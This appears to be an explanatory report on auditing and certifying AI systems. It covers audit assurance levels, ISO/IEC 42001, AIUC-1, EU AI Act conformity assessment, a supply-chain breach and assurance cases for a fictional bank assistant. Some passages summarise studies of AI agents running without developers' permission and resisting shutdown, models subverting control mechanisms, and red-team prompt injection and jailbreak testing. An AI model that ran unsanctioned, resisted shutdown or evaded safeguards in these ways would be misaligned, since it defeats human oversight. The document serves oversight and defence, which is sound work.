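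### Four levels of AI audit

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her. At the highest, she assumes the company may be trying to deceive her. The paper's cost estimates carry "very high uncertainty".

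| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safety filters switched off on request; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
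| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to models' internals; samples of logs; records of decisions; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; failures of basic security controls | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, for example through compromised monitoring or hardware |
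| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor does not verify that the system she tested is the one the company actually runs; that check begins at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 audit would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. Their sample conclusion for that level, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", is worded negatively, as in limited assurance, and its value likewise depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked. The authors include staff of several organisations that carry out such assessments and would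 gain from wider demand for them. Readers therefore have reason to be cautious about how much auditing the authors recommend, but less reason to doubt the limits they describe, because those limits make their own services look less valuable.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 with enough investment. No published engagement appears to have included a stated level since then, so readers have to infer the level from the engagement's terms.

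A pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, may come closest to AAL-2. In February and March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and shared information about how it monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them highly robust against attempts to shut them down.

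The pilot was much broader than a test of one product, but its assessment window was a month. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also describes how much the pilot depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. Companies could also redact non-public details, and METR flagged redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Given these limits, the pilot probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

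Outside assessors have since begun to work on company premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists four of them: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

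OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access for outside researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on each request for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce may disclose which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, so readers can judge how far to rely on those conclusions. Judged by duration, Apollo's work would fit AAL-2 and Transluce's would fit AAL-1. AAL-3 requires the authority to examine anything, and Transluce's terms fall far short of that.

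Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies that signed an accord with the White House have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Auditing without agreed procedures

Brundage and colleagues find no set of criteria for auditing the most capable AI systems that is both universally accepted and detailed enough to use. Financial auditors, by contrast, work from the same standards even when they disagree about a company's accounts. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role, which the review attributes to the likely absence of enforceable standards.

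People who work on AI security see the same gap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The participants ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the field's most important priorities. This suggests that such protocols did not yet exist, although the ranking was not a survey of existing procedures. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI developers. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias.

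Without agreed procedures, the bank could get different conclusions from two competent auditors examining the same input filter. One might send it ten well-known attacks, while the other might spend a month devising new ones. Until the profession agrees on minimum procedures, a customer has to read the description of the method before relying on the opinion.

### What Illinois will ask its auditors

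The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It uses the same thresholds as the laws in California and New York. The developer and the auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

The auditor must judge whether the developer followed its own framework. The Act calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include a duty to comply with the framework, as in California and New York. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) likewise describes the duty as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.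 Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls it an annual compliance audit.

No provision requires the auditor to give an opinion on whether the safeguards work. The closest is a requirement for "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls". The Act's only example of such controls is the appointment and empowerment of senior staff, which suggests that legislators had management arrangements in mind, although an auditor could read the requirement as a reason to test the safeguards by attacking them. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that she read them on its premises and take no notes. The audit provisions do not mention a right to run tests on the models.

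An audit against the framework can still cover effectiveness, because an auditor needs evidence of how often jailbreaks succeed to confirm that a developer has kept a promise about them. If the promise is vaguer, the auditor has little to check. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which will be hard while nobody has agreed on any for this subject. Even so, Illinois goes further than California and New York, which require no such audit.

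### Power's objection, and an answer

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors come to check systems of control instead of the thing controlled. He was writing about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Outsiders find it expensive and difficult to judge whether a hospital treats its patients well. They can more easily examine the hospital's own system for controlling quality, because that system produces documents.

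Power argued that audited organisations adapt by creating records that an auditor can follow. Hospital staff spend time on these records instead of on patients, and the audit reassures the public even though no outsider has examined the treatment. When a scandal exposes the audit's failure, people usually demand more auditing.

An AI security audit can miss controls that don't work. At the bank, an auditor could review the risk register, the risk committee's minutes and a year of signed approvals without testing whether the permission check blocks a forbidden request. In Illinois, a developer could follow a vague framework perfectly and receive a clean report while its filters let attacks through. Power's argument gives the bank good reason to insist on direct tests, but it doesn't show that checking the system of control is a waste of time.

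A direct test in June would have shown that the permission check worked. But sending more forbidden requests would not have shown whether the check would still protect customers in August, because that depended on how the bank released new software. An auditor who examined the release process might have noticed that nothing forced a new tool through the check, and could have warned the bank before its developers made their mistake.

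An audit is also good at finding differences between what an organisation claims and what its records show. A tester learns how a control behaves on the day of the test, while an auditor can review a year of changes and find those that nobody approved. She can ask for evidence that staff would not volunteer, and she has less reason than they do to overlook their colleagues' shortcuts. Some of her most useful requests are routine, such as a list of everyone with an administrator account. At the invented developer, where an administrator could copy the model's weights without approval, that list would have led her to the gap in the two-person rule.

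## What does a certificate certify?

A supplier with thousands of customers couldn't host an auditor from each of them. With certification, one outside body checks the supplier, and every customer can rely on its statement. Customers usually see only a page or two, however, so they need to know what the certifier examined.

### From standard to certificate

ISO/IEC 17000, an international vocabulary standard, defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object may be a product, a process, a management system, a person or an organisation. An attestation is a statement, based on a decision after review, that the object has been shown to fulfil those requirements. A company's attestation about its own product is a declaration. Certification is attestation by a third party, which must be independent of the object's provider and have no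 interest in using the object. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

For a management system, these activities follow one another:

1. A standards body publishes the requirements.
2. An accreditor assesses certifiers. Most countries have one main accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain or RvA in the Netherlands.
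3. A company hires a certifier, whose auditors compare the company's management system with the standard.
4. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit reviews the findings and decides whether to issue a certificate.
5. The auditors return for surveillance, usually once a year. If they find serious problems that the company does not correct, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

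A firm can issue certificates without accreditation, and they can look just as official as accredited ones. A customer can check a certifier's status in the accreditor's public register. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, lists accreditations from UKAS, RvA and the American accreditor ANAB for certifying AI management systems.

### Systems, products and people

A management system is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to run an activity. A certificate for a management system covers how a company works, and the company is not allowed to present it as a certificate for anything it sells.

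A product certificate covers a named product. In August 2026, the accounting firm KPMG announced a certificate for aIQ Capture, an AI agent platform it had developed (KPMG, 2026). The certificate does not cover KPMG's other AI tools.

A person can also hold a credential. Insurance Journal's *Risk & Insurance Education Alliance Opens Enrollment for Certified AI Insurance Credential* (2026) announces one for the insurance trade. Such a credential is evidence of what its holder has learned, but not about any system they work on.

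The bank's supplier could therefore have a certified management system and certified engineers but sell an uncertified model, and its sales staff might describe all three as "certified AI".

### Reading a certificate

Suppose the supplier sends the bank a certificate for its AI management system. The bank should check each entry against the service it buys.

| Entry | Invented example | What to check |
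|---|---|---|
| Object | The supplier's AI management system | The certificate does not cover the model or its filters as products |
| Scope | "Development of language models, Dublin office" | Hosting is missing, and hosting is what the bank pays for |
| Standard and version | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The year identifies the edition, and later editions may require more |
| Dates | Issued 10 March 2026, expires 9 March 2029 | Whether the certificate is still in force, and when the last surveillance audit took place |
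| Certifier and accreditor | Names and marks of both | Whether the accreditation covers this standard |

The scope in this example would disqualify the certificate for the bank's purpose, although everything on it is true. The certificate's 2029 expiry date means that the certifier must repeat the full audit after that date, not that anyone has predicted how the supplier's controls will perform until then.

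### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, and organisations that develop, provide or use AI can seek certification under it. An organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks of its AI work against criteria it sets for itself, and separately assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society.

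Next, the organisation chooses controls for those risks. An annex to the standard lists 38, on subjects such as data quality, testing, event logs and suppliers. The organisation compares its choices with the list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others. The bank should ask for this document along with the certificate, because two certified companies may have chosen different controls.

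The organisation must also check its own work through monitoring, internal audits and reviews by management, and must correct the faults it finds.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. Auditors first review the documents and the design of the management system, then examine how well the organisation puts it into practice, including how it manages AI risks and controls. The certificate lasts three years.

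The second stage seldom involves attacking the controls. Suppose the supplier's procedure requires staff to try 100 known attacks on each new version of its input filter and to release the version only if it blocks at least 70. The auditor picks a release from the past year and asks for the record, which lists 74 blocked attacks and the right manager's approval. The supplier followed its procedure, so the auditor has no deviation to report, even though 26 attacks got through. She could question whether 70 is a sensible threshold for the risk, but the standard sets no minimum.

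Sensiba, an audit firm, likewise notes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. Sensiba has a commercial interest in saying so, since it is preparing to sell audits under a scheme that includes technical tests. But the point is correct, because the standard's requirements cover how an organisation manages AI and let the organisation decide how well each control must perform.

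A certificate can also omit faults that the auditors found. Under the general rules for certifying management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities before it issues a certificate. For minor ones, it only has to accept the company's plan for correcting them. The certificate does not list either kind. Customers can, however, read about deviations in a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

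### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

An auditor who knows nothing about AI could accept a worthless test record. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, therefore sets requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, in addition to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The certifier's staff must understand AI technology and its risks well enough to judge the organisation they audit, and the certifier must allow enough time for the audit.

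The general rules also protect the certifier's impartiality. A certifier may not consult on management systems, because its auditors would then be judging advice from their own employer. The client still pays the certifier and can switch to another, so the rules reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it.

These requirements make it more likely that a competent person has examined the management system, which is useful evidence about whether the supplier tends to notice and correct its mistakes. They do not make the audit a technical test of a filter or monitor.

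### AIUC-1, a scheme with technical tests

Some certification schemes require tests of the system itself. One is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, lists 51 requirements for AIUC-1, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

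In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC says that auditors it has accredited assess the agent's controls. It says it runs the technical tests itself, reviews the material and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months and testing takes place at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that holds one.

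The requirements, in the version of July 2026, include several kinds of test:

- attempts to manipulate the agent, including prompt injection and jailbreaks
- attempts to get harmful or out-of-scope answers from it
- checks for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact
- attempts to make it use its tools for unauthorised actions or to reach restricted information

The last kind comes close to what the bank needs to know about its permission check. A tester who tried to order a card on another customer's account would find the gap that the developers left in August. But if the previous test had taken place just before they added the tool, the gap could stay open for almost three months. The result also depends on the test's scope, because the tester would need to know that the new tool existed.

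Passing a test can also mean different things, because none of the 51 requirements specifies what share of attacks an agent must withstand. KPMG reports that its platform underwent more than 900 technical tests but does not give the results in its announcement. To use such a certificate as evidence, a customer would need to know how many failures the tests found, how serious they were and whether the developer had fixed them.

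For some risks, a developer can meet AIUC-1's requirements with documents alone. The requirements on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons allow a developer to "implement or document guardrails". In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser therefore advises customers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society requirements. He also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate decides which agent, tools and data the audit will cover.

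In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering. It combines the SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

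If the SOC 2 report and AIUC's quarterly tests both keep their usual rules, a customer will learn about the company from the report and about the agent from the tests. The accountant's opinion and the test results will still cover different periods and different things, so a customer should not read the opinion as an accountant's endorsement of the agent's behaviour.

### Who earns from the scheme

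AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. It also helps companies to pass. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's controls, work with the company to close them, and test the agent before the auditor completes the certification audit. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit under the scheme, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate AIUC's involvement.

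A certifier that has helped a company fix its controls has a stake in finding that the fixes worked. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore prohibits certifiers of management systems from combining the two roles. That standard doesn't cover AIUC-1, which is used to certify AI agents, but the same reasoning applies.

Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings proved too generous. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a fair point about agents that AIUC insures, but only for losses that the policy covers and AIUC itself pays. This incentive gives less protection to a customer whose supplier has the certificate but no policy.

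AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification "should not be treated as synonymous with assurance", and that a provider's certificates do not show that a bank has configured a particular use of AI properly. It wants banks to evaluate the deployed system as well. That advice is sound, but it also favours AIUC, which sells assessments of deployed agents and discloses its commercial interest.

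Older schemes also involve commercial interests. Certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify, and AICPA's members earn money from SOC 2 examinations. In "Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility", AICPA's own Journal of Accountancy reported accountants' warnings that high-volume work may reduce quality and objectivity.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires conformity assessment for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Some of these systems are parts of products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Others stand alone, including systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers of both kinds must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

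For most stand-alone systems, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. Under ISO/IEC 17000, this is a declaration rather than a certification because no third party takes part. A CE mark on credit-scoring software is therefore the provider's own statement, although the provider faces penalties if it is false.

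A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, must use one if they have not fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or if no such standards exist. If they have applied the standards, they may assess their own systems instead. For AI inside a regulated product, the provider follows the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. Certificates from notified bodies last at most four years for stand-alone systems and five years for AI in products.

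Harmonised standards are European standards that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless authorities show otherwise. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. Software Improvement Group, a software consultancy, reports that the European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the harmonised standards.

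A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Providers of systems that keep learning can describe expected changes in advance, and those changes then don't trigger a new assessment. A customer can also take on the provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system. If the bank bought credit-scoring software and substantially modified it, the bank would have to assess the modified system itself.

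### Which duties apply in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems shortly before they were due to take effect. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and is in force. The Council of the EU gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists conformity assessment among the postponed duties. The new dates apply whether or not the harmonised standards are ready.

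| Start date | Duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and rules on AI literacy | In effect |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | In effect |
| 2 August 2026 | General application, including duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI | In effect |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 | In effect |
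| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The dates for duties already in effect come from Legiscope, a compliance company, and those for marking content come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

If the bank operates in the EU, its customers must already be able to tell that the assistant is an AI system. The assistant does not need a conformity assessment, now or after December 2027, because answering customers and changing their contact details are not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Credit scoring is on the list, but a provider can lawfully sell credit-scoring software in December 2026 without such an assessment. A supplier that already advertises its software as "EU AI Act certified" should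 be able to name the certifier, the requirements and the legal basis.

### LiteLLM and Delve

In March 2026, LiteLLM was involved in two separate scandals. The company makes an AI gateway, which is software that lets developers reach more than 100 models through a single interface. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM's website advertised the company as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified". ISO/IEC 27001 is the standard for information security management systems. "Certified" is the wrong word for SOC 2, because a SOC 2 examination ends in an accountant's report, not a certificate.

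On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. They collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from computers where developers installed them, and sent the data to an outside server. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, but that was long enough to matter because developers were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day at the end of the month. A researcher at FutureSearch, the firm that says it first reported the problem, found that a bug in the malware had caused the crash that led to its discovery.

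LiteLLM traced the breach to Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. Attackers had compromised Trivy five days earlier. The build process did not require a specific version of Trivy, and it gave the compromised scanner access to long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The company's hosted service and official Docker image, a packaged version of the software, did not depend on the malicious releases.

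The other scandal concerned Delve, a startup that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work. Days before the attack, an anonymous writer who claims to work for one of Delve's customers accused the company of faking compliance (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to DeepDelver, Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, and wrote auditors' conclusions that audit firms then approved without proper checks. DeepDelver also says that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations and included a SOC 2 report, ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 went to the penetration test, it would pay only $30 an hour.

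The accusers drew on a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of audit reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis that found nearly identical standard text, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type 2 reports gave the auditor's conclusion in identical words, with the same word missing. Accountants use standard wording for their opinions, so the repetition proves that the reports shared a template but does not prove that nobody tested the controls. The more damaging allegation is that some conclusions were written before the audit period had ended, when no honest auditor could have reached them.

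Delve denies the accusations. It says it doesn't conduct audits or issue reports, that independent licensed auditors reach the final opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor. It describes the allegedly fake evidence as standard templates. On 24 March it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. The accounts by IANS and TechInformed run to the end of March and contain no finding against Delve by a court, regulator or professional body. LiteLLM said on 30 March it would seek new certification with a different compliance supplier, Vanta, and independent auditors.

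A breach doesn't prove that a certificate was false, because a company with a genuine certificate can still be breached. Nobody has shown that LiteLLM's own reports rested on fabricated evidence, so we can't conclude that it was hacked because its certificates were fake. An honest and careful auditor might have noticed the exposed credentials in the build process, or might have drawn her sample elsewhere and missed them. Even if she had given LiteLLM a clean report, attackers could still have compromised Trivy the following week.

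The accusations against Delve would matter even if nobody had attacked LiteLLM, because a certificate or report adds nothing to a company's own word unless someone independent has checked the evidence, and customers rarely see that work. IANS advises companies to confirm in writing that their auditors designed and carried out their own tests. The bank can ask its supplier for the same confirmation and the full SOC 2 report, and can look up the certifier in the accreditor's register. These steps take an afternoon and would expose a careless forgery, though a corrupt auditor could still sign the confirmation.

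## What does assurance add?

Even a genuine certificate for the supplier would give the bank's managers no reason to believe that their own permission check works. Assurance provides such reasons and sets them out so that other people can examine them. NIST defines it as whatever justifies confidence that a claim about security or privacy "has been or will be achieved". NIST adapted the wording from ISO/IEC 15026-1, an international standard on systems and software. ISO (2025) published the current edition in December 2025.

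### What follows from the definition

NIST's glossary also keeps older definitions of assurance, one of which is confidence that a system's whole set of security controls is effective. The newer definition is stricter because it ties confidence to a claim, which can be specific enough to disprove. For example, a single request could disprove the claim that the permission check refuses all changes to other customers' phone numbers, while no test result would settle whether "the assistant is secure".

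The words "or will be" extend assurance into the future. An auditor's opinion on the year to June covers past events. A claim about next month also needs a reason to expect that the system will still resemble the one that was tested, such as a release process that blocks untested tools. The ISO standard is of limited help with this because it excludes the assurance of services operated on an ongoing basis, such as the bank's assistant.

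Confidence also comes in degrees. An older edition of NIST's catalogue of controls, in a passage headed *Assurance and Trustworthiness*, bases the degree of confidence on the depth and coverage of the evidence, and calls for only limited confidence in low-impact systems. A team that attacks one of the assistant's tools for a month produces deep evidence with poor coverage. A script that sends one forbidden request to every tool produces shallow evidence with good coverage, which would have been more useful in August.

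Justified confidence can fall even when the system stays the same. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after it found a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. The discovery showed that Anthropic's safeguards deserved less credit than it had given them, though it did not change what the risk had been during those months.

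### An assurance case for the permission check

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. NIST's *assurance case* entry lists a top-level claim, a systematic argument, the underlying evidence and explicit assumptions.

Suppose an engineer at the bank writes one in November. She calls a request "forbidden" if the assistant asks to change contact details or order a card on any account except the logged-in customer's. She claims that no more than one forbidden request in 1,000 takes effect in the configuration now running.

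She derives that figure from the board's limit of one wrongful change per million conversations, which she applies to card orders too. If the model makes a forbidden request in at most one conversation in 1,000, and at most one in 1,000 of those requests takes effect, the bank stays within the limit:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Counting incidents would take the bank two and a half years. The engineer can support her factor in the product with about 3,000 forbidden requests, if all of them fail, and a program can send that many in an afternoon. The requests must differ in ways that matter, because sending ordinary code the same request 3,000 times mostly repeats one test. The other factor is still an assumption, and it could easily be wrong because attackers repeat whatever works on the model.

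Her argument has four steps, and she looks for evidence for each in the documents that the bank already holds.

| Step in the argument | Evidence it needs | What the bank holds | Position in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool that can change contact details or order a card sends its requests through the check | A list of tools from the running system, and a trace of a request from each | An executive's declaration in the April filing; an audit that covered only the tool for contact details | False since August |
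| The check learns who is logged in from the login system, so nothing the model writes can affect the comparison | A review of the code | Nothing | Unknown |
| The check refuses forbidden requests, even when servers are overloaded | About 3,000 varied requests, some during an overload | February's red-team report: 300 requests to change contact details, all refused, none during an overload | Supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, for one tool in February |
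| The tested configuration is the one now running | A record of both configurations | The date of the February test | False, because the bank has added a tool |

The audit adds a little to the third step. If the auditor matched every change of contact details to an approval, the bank knows that the check ran throughout the year to June, but not how the check would have handled a forbidden request. The filing adds least, because the executive signed a statement repeating the first step's claim but gave no grounds for it.

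The engineer can find the fault in the first row without attacking anything. To fill in the row, she has to list the tools in the running system. She finds two, but the filing and the audit covered only one.

Below the table she writes her assumptions. She assumes that the model makes forbidden requests as rarely as she supposed. She also assumes that the login system identifies customers correctly, so her claim doesn't cover a thief with a stolen password. She then lists facts that would defeat the claim, so that her colleagues can look for them. Examples are a tool that reaches accounts without going through the check, a setting that approves requests when the check is slow to answer, and a staff account that can switch the check off. The case fails because the card tool already reaches accounts without going through the check.

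Routing card orders through the check would not be enough on its own. Srivastava treats every fix as a new claim that needs its own evidence, so the engineer would have to test the new route with forbidden card orders before relying on it.

### A ladder for controls and a scale for testers

A board responsible for forty controls can't read forty assurance cases at every meeting. In R-BED, Srivastava proposes a shorter record that assigns each control one of four levels according to how well it is supported. To reach a level, a control must also meet the requirements of every level below it.

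| Level | What somebody has established | What this means for the permission check |
|---|---|---|
| L0, Present | The control exists and is on record | An entry in the risk register |
| L1, Designed | Reviewers found that it works outside the model's judgment, that the model controls no path around it, and that it fails safely | A review of the code and of every tool's route |
| L2, Observed | Its measured effectiveness under stated test conditions meets a threshold fixed in advance | About 3,000 forbidden requests, all refused |
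| L3, Verified | An independent party has verified the measurements | Someone outside the engineer's reporting line checks the tests |

The bank's check blocked 300 forbidden requests in February, but it is at L0 because nobody has recorded a review of its design. A review in November would not raise it to L1, because the model can now order cards without going through the check.

A separate scale describes whoever produced the evidence:

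- **I0:** the team that builds or operates the system
- **I1:** a separate team in the same reporting line
- **I2:** another part of the organisation, which reports to different managers
- **I3:** an outsider with no commercial stake in the result

A control can reach L3 only with evidence verified at I2 or I3. A strict reading of I3 may exclude a testing firm that hopes the bank will hire it again. Anthropic used two kinds of reviewer for its first safety case (an assurance case whose claim is about safety) on misalignment. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker from Anthropic describes an internal stress-testing team that checked the facts and wrote a critique. That team would count as I1 or I2, depending on its reporting line. METR, which also reviewed the case and had no financial relationship with Anthropic,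 would count as I3. Both reviewers disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion.

Srivastava applies the method to a made-up refund assistant, which has a check much like the bank's. Testers try to force 25 refunds above the permitted limit, and none goes through. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, which is above the 10% threshold, so he marks the claim "unresolved", a status that never counts as safe in his scheme. After the developers add an independent control, reviewers from outside the team try to force 60 more refunds. None goes through, the upper limit falls to 6.0%, and the claim becomes "supported" for that version and period. Even then, the assistant is allowed to handle only 5% of customers' requests for 30 days, because there is no evidence from real use that it never completes an unauthorised refund.

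Srivastava presents the ladder as an unvalidated proposal. He treats even the idea that independent testers find failures a team misses in its own work as a hypothesis for future study. He also warns that a record can satisfy all his rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. The levels give the bank a compact vocabulary, and requiring a design review before crediting test results is sensible, but there is no evidence yet that boards make better decisions with the levels.

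### From test results to an estimate of risk

The engineer could take her threshold from the board's limit. A developer whose model might help someone build a weapon has a harder problem, because red-team results alone don't show how much harm the remaining weaknesses would cause. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how an invented developer could connect red-team results to harm. The developer claims that its assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount to the expected harm from one kind of misuse.

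1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice attacker would ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get useful answers past the safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost an attacker, which a different red team measures, and extrapolates the curves.
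4. An "uplift model" turns the extra time into an estimate of harm.

The model treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a day. Without safeguards, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Evading the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days, after which the novice has the same answers and so the same chance of success:

p_with(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_without(*r*/*Q*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker needs 200 requests and makes ten a day, which takes 20 days. Evading the safeguards adds another 60 days, for a total of 80. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only one in 50 would persist for 80, the safeguards cut the number who reach that point by a factor of 25.

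To estimate the harm in a year, the developer averages the chance of success over the time that attackers are willing to spend:

harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ p(*t*) f(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a success, and f(*t*) describes how the time spent varies between attackers. The developer does the calculation for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for one without any assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

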